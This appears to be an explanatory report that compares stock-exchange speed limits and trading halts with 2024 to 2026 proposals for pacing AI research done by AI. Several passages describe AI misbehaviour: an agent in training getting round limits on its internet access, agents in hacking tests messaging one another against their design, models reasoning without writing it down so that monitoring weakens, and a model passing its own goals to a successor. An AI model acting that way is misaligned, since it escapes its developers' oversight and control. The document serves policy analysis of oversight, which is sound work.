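The fund company had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts it sold and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program finished the sale in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company, partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

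The program kept selling after the halt. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold more than half of its total after that, mostly while the price was rising. The five-second halt seems to have helped by giving buyers time to come back.

A single crash is not enough to prove that the halt caused the recovery. The best comparison is with the stock market, which had no such mechanism. CME Group, the exchange's owner, testified that the E-Mini stopped falling at the halt while shares kept falling steeply. But CME was defending its own system, and CFTC and SEC staff found that the main fund tracking the same index recovered soon after the E-Mini did. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also thought the halt had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

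A second crisis, in individual shares, illustrates a risk of slowing machines to the pace of human review. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check whether the data were wrong, how much the firm had lost and whether exchanges might later cancel its trades. Many firms then offered to buy and sell fewer shares or withdrew altogether. Some traded by hand but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000.

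Stopping the whole E-Mini market for five seconds probably calmed it, but when firms stopped trading separately, everyone else had to trade in a market with fewer buyers. A pause for human review can likewise do harm if it stops the machines that keep a system stable while the others keep running.

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The SEC introduced automatic halts for every share in the S&P 500, according to a New York Times account reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The new halts addressed a weakness in CME's halts, which had covered only futures. Traders had spread the fall from futures to shares by buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares.

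### The 350-microsecond delay

IEX, an American stock exchange since 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. If it delayed everything equally, the fastest trader would still arrive first. The delay works because IEX can immediately update pegged orders, whose price follows the best price in the wider market. By the time a fast trader's order gets through, IEX has usually replaced the out-of-date price.

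IEX brought shares onto its new exchange in alphabetical order. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) compared the shares that had moved with those still waiting and found that trading costs fell on average. This is good evidence because a company's place in the alphabet has little to do with how its shares trade. But IEX began exchange trading in each share and applied the delay to it at the same time, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two effects. According to Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality*, IEX contributed no more to price discovery (the process by which trading reveals what a share is worth) as an exchange than it had as a private trading venue.

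The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opposed IEX's delay and then copied it, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reports. It introduced the same 350 microseconds in 2017 on NYSE American, its market for smaller companies, and announced in November 2019 that it would remove them. NYSE (2019) published these averages to explain the decision:

| NYSE American shares | January to June 2017 | August 2017 to October 2019 |
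|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (no unit given) | 208.2 | 292.4 |
| Shares on offer at the best price | 2,762 | 1,197 |
| Share of trading in these companies | 12.1% | 11.5% |

The spread grew by 40 percent, but NYSE had no comparison group, and the delay was not the only thing it changed. Before the switch, The Trade reported that the exchange would close its trading floor as it moved to a new computer system. NYSE partly blamed the wider spread on losing the floor's human market makers and planned to bring them back. Zhu (2022), in a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, compared daily data from before and after the delays at IEX and NYSE American began. IEX's delay improved the market overall, while NYSE American's made little difference. Both delays lasted 350 microseconds, so the effect must depend on more than their length.

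*Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) models exchanges that sell fast connections to traders and finds that a longer delay can also raise the demand for speed. The result is theoretical, but it gives reason to doubt that slowing a system always makes its users less eager to be fast.

### Matching orders in batches

To remove the race itself, Budish and colleagues propose that an exchange collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would normally have time to withdraw its $10.00 offer before the batch closed. If it failed, its nine rivals would all be bidding in the same batch. They would gain nothing by arriving first, so they would have to outbid one another, pushing the price towards $10.05.

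Speed would still matter just before a batch closes. A firm that reacts 0.1 milliseconds faster than another benefits only when news arrives in the 0.1-millisecond window in which it can still meet the deadline and the slower firm can't. With 100-millisecond batches, that happens for one piece of news in a thousand.

The best test of batches comes from an exchange that gave them up. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders about every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues studied its 100 largest companies from November 2019 to July 2020. They split the cost of a trade into two parts:

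Trading cost = adverse selection + other costs and profits of the market maker

Suppose the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is 10.00 Taiwan dollars and a buyer pays 10.02. The study doubles the difference to count both a purchase and a later sale, so the cost is 0.04. If the midpoint has risen to 10.015 after 15 seconds, the market maker sold too cheaply, and adverse selection accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04. The remaining 0.01 covers the market maker's other costs and profit.

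After the switch to continuous trading, the part of trading costs due to adverse selection rose substantially. The rest fell by less, so trading became more expensive overall. The increase came from frequently traded shares, while for the least traded shares the two changes cancelled out. Results were mixed on several measures of how accurately prices reflected information.

The switch came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, in a month when a two-week sell-off cut the market's value by $340 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Indriawan and colleagues therefore compared Taiwan with South Korea, whose response to the pandemic was similar, and repeated the analysis over several periods. They measured costs less exactly under the old system than under the new one, because they had to treat the prices of unfilled orders as if they were continuous quotes.

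Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) studied the same switch and reached the opposite conclusion. The firm found narrower spreads, more stable prices and more trading under the continuous system, according to The Trade. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in how exchanges run. The academic study's comparison with Korea makes it more convincing on costs.

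Budish, Cramton and Shim also told the CFTC in a letter that trading in batches would make small flash crashes less likely because more shares would be on offer at each price. This follows from their theory, but neither study supports it. The Taiwanese evidence on stability is limited, and the one firm that reports on it found the opposite.

### Where the trading goes

There is only weak evidence that traders leave an exchange in large numbers when it slows them down. NYSE American's share of trading in its own listed companies fell by only 0.6 percentage points after it introduced the delay, and the closing of the floor could explain the drop.

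The evidence that delays redirect trading is clearer in Canada. TSX Alpha, one of several competing exchanges there, delayed most orders by one to three milliseconds but let traders pay a higher fee to add and cancel offers without waiting. Fast market makers on Alpha could then withdraw an offer while a buyer's order was still held up. Their profits rose because the delay separated the orders that were safer to trade against from the rest. Market makers on other exchanges lost out, and the market as a whole became worse. Some business therefore moved to Alpha, and the costs fell on exchanges without a delay.

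Exchanges have a stronger reason than traders to drop a limit. Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading, probably because fast firms were again taking out-of-date offers, and exchanges earn more when volume rises. The Taiwanese exchange gave other reasons for switching, saying that continuous trading would be more efficient and give investors more information before they trade. But Indriawan and colleagues think the income helps explain why so few exchanges have adopted batch auctions, even where they would lower costs for investors. In 2021 Cboe, an American exchange operator, received permission to run batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading there as well.

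An AI provider that charges by the token has a similar incentive, because limiting its models' output would reduce its income even if it made the public safer.

### Too short for a person to act

These rules do little to restore human review. The table compares them with the human reading rate of 238 words a minute and a model that writes 50 tokens a second.

| Rule | Length | Words an adult can read | Tokens the model can write |
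|---|---|---|---|
| IEX and NYSE American delay | 350 microseconds | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| TSX Alpha delay | 1 to 3 milliseconds | About 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Batches proposed by Budish and colleagues | 100 milliseconds | 0.4 | 5 |
| Taiwanese batches; CME halt | 5 seconds | 20 | 250 |

People need about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, roughly 700 times as long as IEX's delay. SEC staff regard any delay shorter than a millisecond as negligible, according to an opinion article in Markets Media. The rules with shorter intervals remove one machine's advantage over another. Only the five-second rules give a person time to react, and even those leave no time to investigate. In the 2010 crash, firms' staff needed about 15 minutes to check their data and return to the market.

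Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that automation helped cause the 2010 Flash Crash but also helped end it, because the exchange had programmed a trading halt in advance for events too fast for people to handle. He concluded that designers should build in automatic safeguards instead of relying on people to supervise a running system. OpenAI reasoned similarly after the Hugging Face attack when it called for safeguards as fast as its agents. On this reading, the crash supports automatic shutdowns much more than it supports holding AI to human pace.

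### What AI developers could copy

An exchange can enforce a speed limit because every order has to pass through its computers. Running a thousand copies of a trading program does not avoid the delay, since each copy's orders wait at the same gateway. An AI provider has a comparable gateway for models that run only on its own servers. It could pause every copy of those models at once, but not a competitor's models or those that anyone can download. A halt by one provider would resemble CME's halt in futures, which left related markets open.

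Exchanges also use a simple trigger, halting trading when a price falls too far too fast, so nobody has to decide whether a trader means harm. AI misbehaviour rarely shows up in one number, which is partly why Ma and Forzani left open when to use their throttle. A simple trigger could still work in some cases. OpenAI meant the agents in its hacking tests to work separately, so software could have halted the tests at the first message between them. That might have worked better than the staff review of 27 June, which let the tests continue.

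Cancelling trades has no general equivalent in AI. A software company can undo a bad code change, but nobody can recall stolen data or a published method for making a weapon. The exchanges could repair part of the damage from a crash that same evening, so their experience makes brief automatic halts look safer than they would be for AI.

Another difference is that a speed limit would sacrifice more in AI than in trading. Traders profit from speed mainly by beating other traders, so a delay that affects them all equally does little harm to the investors they serve. AI speed also produces useful work, which a cap would delay even if every competitor obeyed it. Slowing everyone equally would do less harm where the gain comes from being faster than rivals, as in part of the competition between AI companies and countries.

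Exchanges limit actions instead of thought, and this may be the feature that transfers best to AI. A cap on a model's reasoning does not slow an ordinary program the model wrote, but a delay at a gateway slows the actions of both. A bank could hold large transfers for an hour, whoever requested them, and a company could delay every change to its network by a set time. An hour would give people time to check what was about to happen, whereas a delay of 350 microseconds only helps other machines.

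## Pacing AI research done by AI: proposals from 2024 to 2026

Some of the AI work that worries researchers most takes place inside the companies that build AI, so it never passes through a gateway like a stock exchange's. These companies' models write code, run experiments and help design their successors. Since 2024, several groups have proposed limits on this work. Most of the proposals restrict which models may do AI research, or how much computation the research may use, rather than how fast a model thinks.

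### When each model helps to build the next

If a company takes 12 months to build a model, and each new model lets it build the next one in two thirds of the time, the next three models would take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. However many models it built, the total time would never exceed 36 months. Safety testers who need four months for each model would fall behind at the fourth. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form an intelligence explosion.

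Real progress would probably be less abrupt. If three of the 12 months are spent on training runs and experiments that better researchers cannot shorten, every model takes at least three months to build. The testers would still fall behind, but at the seventh model instead of the fourth.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. Willison describes an OpenAI chart showing that AI spending per researcher roughly quadrupled between July and late August. In an index Anthropic published in September,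 the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

The companies produced all of these figures themselves. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and OpenAI's numbers measure effort and spending, not results. The two companies measure different things, so nobody can use the figures to tell which is further ahead. Both sets of figures indicate that the use of AI in AI research grew quickly during 2026.

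OpenAI looks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that its models write down. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that this method was becoming less dependable, partly because models can now do more without putting their reasoning into words. Slowing such a model down would give a supervisor more time to check its written reasoning, but wouldn't make the model write much more of it down.

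### A ban on AI improving AI

The strictest proposal is *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. It aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, and one of its four safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The others would rule out AI systems that can break out of their environment, have no known bounds, or have superhuman general intelligence.

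The plan would forbid any AI to play "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". A programmer could still let an AI assistant correct typing errors or write trivial functions, but a language model could not train itself by adjusting its own parameters. The stated purpose is to keep the feedback loop "slow and supervisable". Research could move only as fast as the people doing it, even without a limit on tokens or FLOP/s. Running more copies of an AI would not speed it up, since no copy could play a major role.

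The blogger starship006 (2024) objected that the line between major and minor help would be either too strict to implement or too loose to matter. Developers often use a short program to search for the best training settings. The blogger would call that program trivial, even though its whole purpose is to improve an AI. Programmers also let an assistant draft a function and then edit it, and nobody can say when the time saved becomes a major contribution. AI companies would resist the rule as hard as they could, because it hinders the research they exist to do. The blogger preferred a less burdensome plan based on control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards hold even if the model tries to get around them.

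The plan's authors replied that the rule is narrower than it looks, because it applies only to "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation, and not to software that people wrote themselves. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system are found systems. The reply therefore doesn't settle how much help from a language model is too much.

Both the ban's likely effect on developers and the reason for the ban have grown since that exchange. In 2024 the ban would mainly have deprived developers of some help with their code. On OpenAI's figures for August 2026, it would remove about three quarters of the workdays that go into the company's research, if an agent's workday counts the same as a person's. ControlAI has kept the idea in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which lists automated AI research, alongside hacking, among the "superintelligence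 precursors" that countries should prohibit, and adds a licensing system for advanced AI.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a much lighter version in June 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI (the most capable systems), while everyone else could use it for that work. Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, and that no company could build up a dangerous lead. But the company in second place could use the best model to overtake the first, which would move the frontier. Howard does not want to slow AI down, but was arguing that a company that says it does should start with itself.

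### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories warned that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

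The open letter's signatories did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi suggests that so many people signed because someone who doubts that a slowdown is necessary can still want the option. He reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff signed. The signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

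Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by praising what the bridge could do for commuters. He also doubted that the "security measures" and "oversight" the signatories wanted time to develop could restrain AI once it was improving itself quickly.

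The letter does not specify what the tools would limit or when they should be used. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Washington think tank IFP, suggests that the government specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its computation and staff toward other work, such as serving customers and building new applications.

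### Four ways to pace American companies

A week after the letter appeared, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published detailed rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of ability is developed in a country. It offers four options and calls all of them tentative.

Under a temporary pause, the government would stop companies from improving their best models, including those they use only internally. It could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their computation on external inference, running existing models for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money but would have no computation left for training. They might prepare by generating training data before the pause began, and their staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently. To illustrate why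 human research could matter, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, worth about two years of progress.

**Minimum shares of computation.** Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computation on customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. They would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and count that computation as spent on customers.

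Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would make companies publish the code and results instead. A company that used the computation set aside for safety to improve its models would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent, allow some exceptions for secrets such as a model's design, and raise the share once the system worked.

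**Older models for AI research.** One proposal would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do or assist AI research. Customers would often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, whereas companies now often use their best models internally first. The delay would also postpone when the AI used for research is capable enough to sabotage it or pass its own goals to its successor.

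One proposal would cap the risk a company may create. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to keep the combined estimate below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

### Slower work or later models

These options can slow research, and therefore the arrival of new models, but none of them limits serial speed. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would still do so, and defenders of a computer network would have no extra time to respond to an attack by an agent.

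| Proposal | What happens to AI work | What happens to new models |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | AI stops doing most AI research; other work continues at full speed | Arrive at the pace of human research |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No change | No change until governments build and use the tools |
| Pause | AI research inside companies stops; work for customers may grow | Stop, apart from models already finished |
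| Minimum shares | Less AI research, by copies that run as fast as before | Arrive later |
| Nine-month rule | Weaker models do the AI research, at full speed | Arrive later, especially if progress is fast |
| Ceiling on risk | Depends on how companies reduce their risk | Arrive later when assessors judge the work dangerous |

The minimum shares work like a cap on total research compute, set as a percentage. Running more copies does not get around the cap, because all of them draw on the same 5 percent. Still, on the figures used earlier for Aguirre's ceiling, a company with 100,000 H100 chips could use its 5 percent to run half a million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. That is an upper bound, but it suggests that the rule would limit training runs and large experiments much more than it would limit thinking.

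A fixed percentage also allows more research as a company's computation grows. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computation would, for a total of 10 percent. A company that had used half its computation for research would then effectively have a fifth as much. If it doubled its hardware every year, it would return to the old amount in a little over two years.

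The nine-month rule is the closest of the four proposals to a speed limit, because it adds a delay to the feedback loop. A model that finished training today could not help build a successor for nine months, however fast it thinks or however many copies the company runs. Researchers would lose little if a new generation appeared every nine months, since their models would be one generation old, but they would be nine generations behind if one appeared every month.

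Commenters on the AI Futures Project post pointed out two weaknesses in the rule. Companies would accumulate more capable models without learning from their own use how well those models behave. And it is unclear when training ends, since developers keep adjusting a model after its main training run. A company could also improve an old model without training it. In the video game experiments described earlier, written instructions from a better model nearly doubled a weaker model's score.

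### Why the group prefers a ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project compared the rules by running them through its own forecasting model. It started the compute shares from the milestone it calls Automated Coder, when AI can do all of software engineering. The minimum shares added most of their extra time while AI was still relatively weak. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the shares at lower levels of ability and slower progress at higher ones. These projections rest on the forecasters' own estimates of how AI will develop, so they are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting how many months each would add.

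The group wants most of the delay to come late. Stronger models are more dangerous, and they can also do more of the safety research and help governments adapt, so an extra month with them is worth more than an extra month with weaker ones. A ceiling on risk would concentrate the delay in the period when models are most dangerous. It would also give companies a reason to take precautions other than waiting. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, slowing down would help, but withdrawing the model until the company had a remedy would matter more. Companies could also stay under the ceiling by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or by paying for closer monitoring.

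The example limit of 1 percent a month comes from a rough calculation. The group supposes that going from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything would take 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes power from people. It thinks regulation could cut that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, it says, that means about 1 percent per company per month.

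A slower pace adds months of risk, so the monthly limit has to fall to keep the total risk from rising. If the risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1 percent risk a month reach a total of 40 percent after 17 months, which is slightly less than the full-speed period. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total of almost 60 percent, and keeping the total at 40 percent would require a limit of about 0.6 percent.

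The group acknowledges that even a 1 percent monthly risk is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a 1 percent monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour. The group expects companies to find even this limit very hard to meet.

It also concedes that the ceiling depends on people's judgment. Companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and a government could punish a company it disliked by choosing hostile assessors. Fixed shares of computation are easier to check and apply to everyone equally. The ceiling would also do little to encourage safety research that brings benefits only in the long run. The group regards the ceiling as the best system if governments run it well, but recommends starting with the simpler rules and building up the expertise the ceiling requires. That order seems more realistic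 because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure existential risk.

### Rivals, China and stolen models

A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to competitors that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma. All might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each gains by racing, whatever the others do. A rule that binds every American company removes this problem within the United States, which is why the letter's signatories turned to the government.

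The proposal does not bind China. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead by four to eight months. But much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If American companies stopped, China would have less to copy, and the group thinks catching up would take about a year, twice as long as Scher and colleagues estimated.

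So the group sees room for a temporary slowdown. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. China might also slow down too, since its government has its own reasons to want AI to develop safely. One reader replied that slowing down hands China "the keys to the kingdom", and that the more dangerous AI is, the more important it is for Western countries to win.

The reader's argument assumes that American companies can keep their lead from being stolen or copied. According to the AI Futures Project, the companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined government, so China might obtain the most dangerous systems soon after their developers finish them. Slowing research while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a longer lead once AI becomes superhuman. Better security is less effective against distillation, because a customer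 can copy a model by training another one on its answers. The minimum share of computation for customers might make distillation worse, because more computation would go into serving them. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown helps China, but it justifies only a short slowdown. The extra year is an estimate, and a government would need to know how far China had progressed to judge when to speed up again. Scher and colleagues doubt that even a five-year pause would be long enough.

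The AI Futures Project wants an agreement with China for anything longer. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, describes a verified deal that would forbid rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Unused chips would pile up during a long agreement and could power a very fast race if it collapsed. Kokotajlo's plan would let each side destroy the other's newer hardware if that happened.

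### Legal powers and access to the companies

The AI Futures Project says the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. One reader disagreed, arguing that no statute mentions shares of computation or limits on AI research, and that courts have recently resisted using emergency powers for new purposes. Congress would have to pass a new law, and an agency would then have to write and defend detailed rules. The reader estimated that this would take four to six years in total, finishing well after the group expects Automated Coder, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

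Others answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government already holds back models without a law written for the purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that the government can act quickly on a model's release, but not that it can limit what a company does with its own computers.

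Most of the options also depend on auditors inside the companies. METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily and could withdraw it. A reader noted that a company might cooperate until an audit threatened to delay its training. Bank examiners avoid this problem because the law requires banks to give them access.

### Pauses and positions since August

Companies have meanwhile paused some work on their own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, this pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses delayed new models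 but did not slow those already in use.

In September, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Agents need tools for most of their work, so this is the clearest recent case of a company halting work done by AI, though it stopped the work rather than slowing it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

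Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei made a similar case in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation, and committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken in July of a "need" to slow development. He agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

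According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. His example supports leaving the decision to each company. However, a company has a commercial reason to delay a model it finds faulty, and much less reason to wait when the danger comes from the pace of the whole industry.

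President Trump has rejected a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord does not commit them to slow their research. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".
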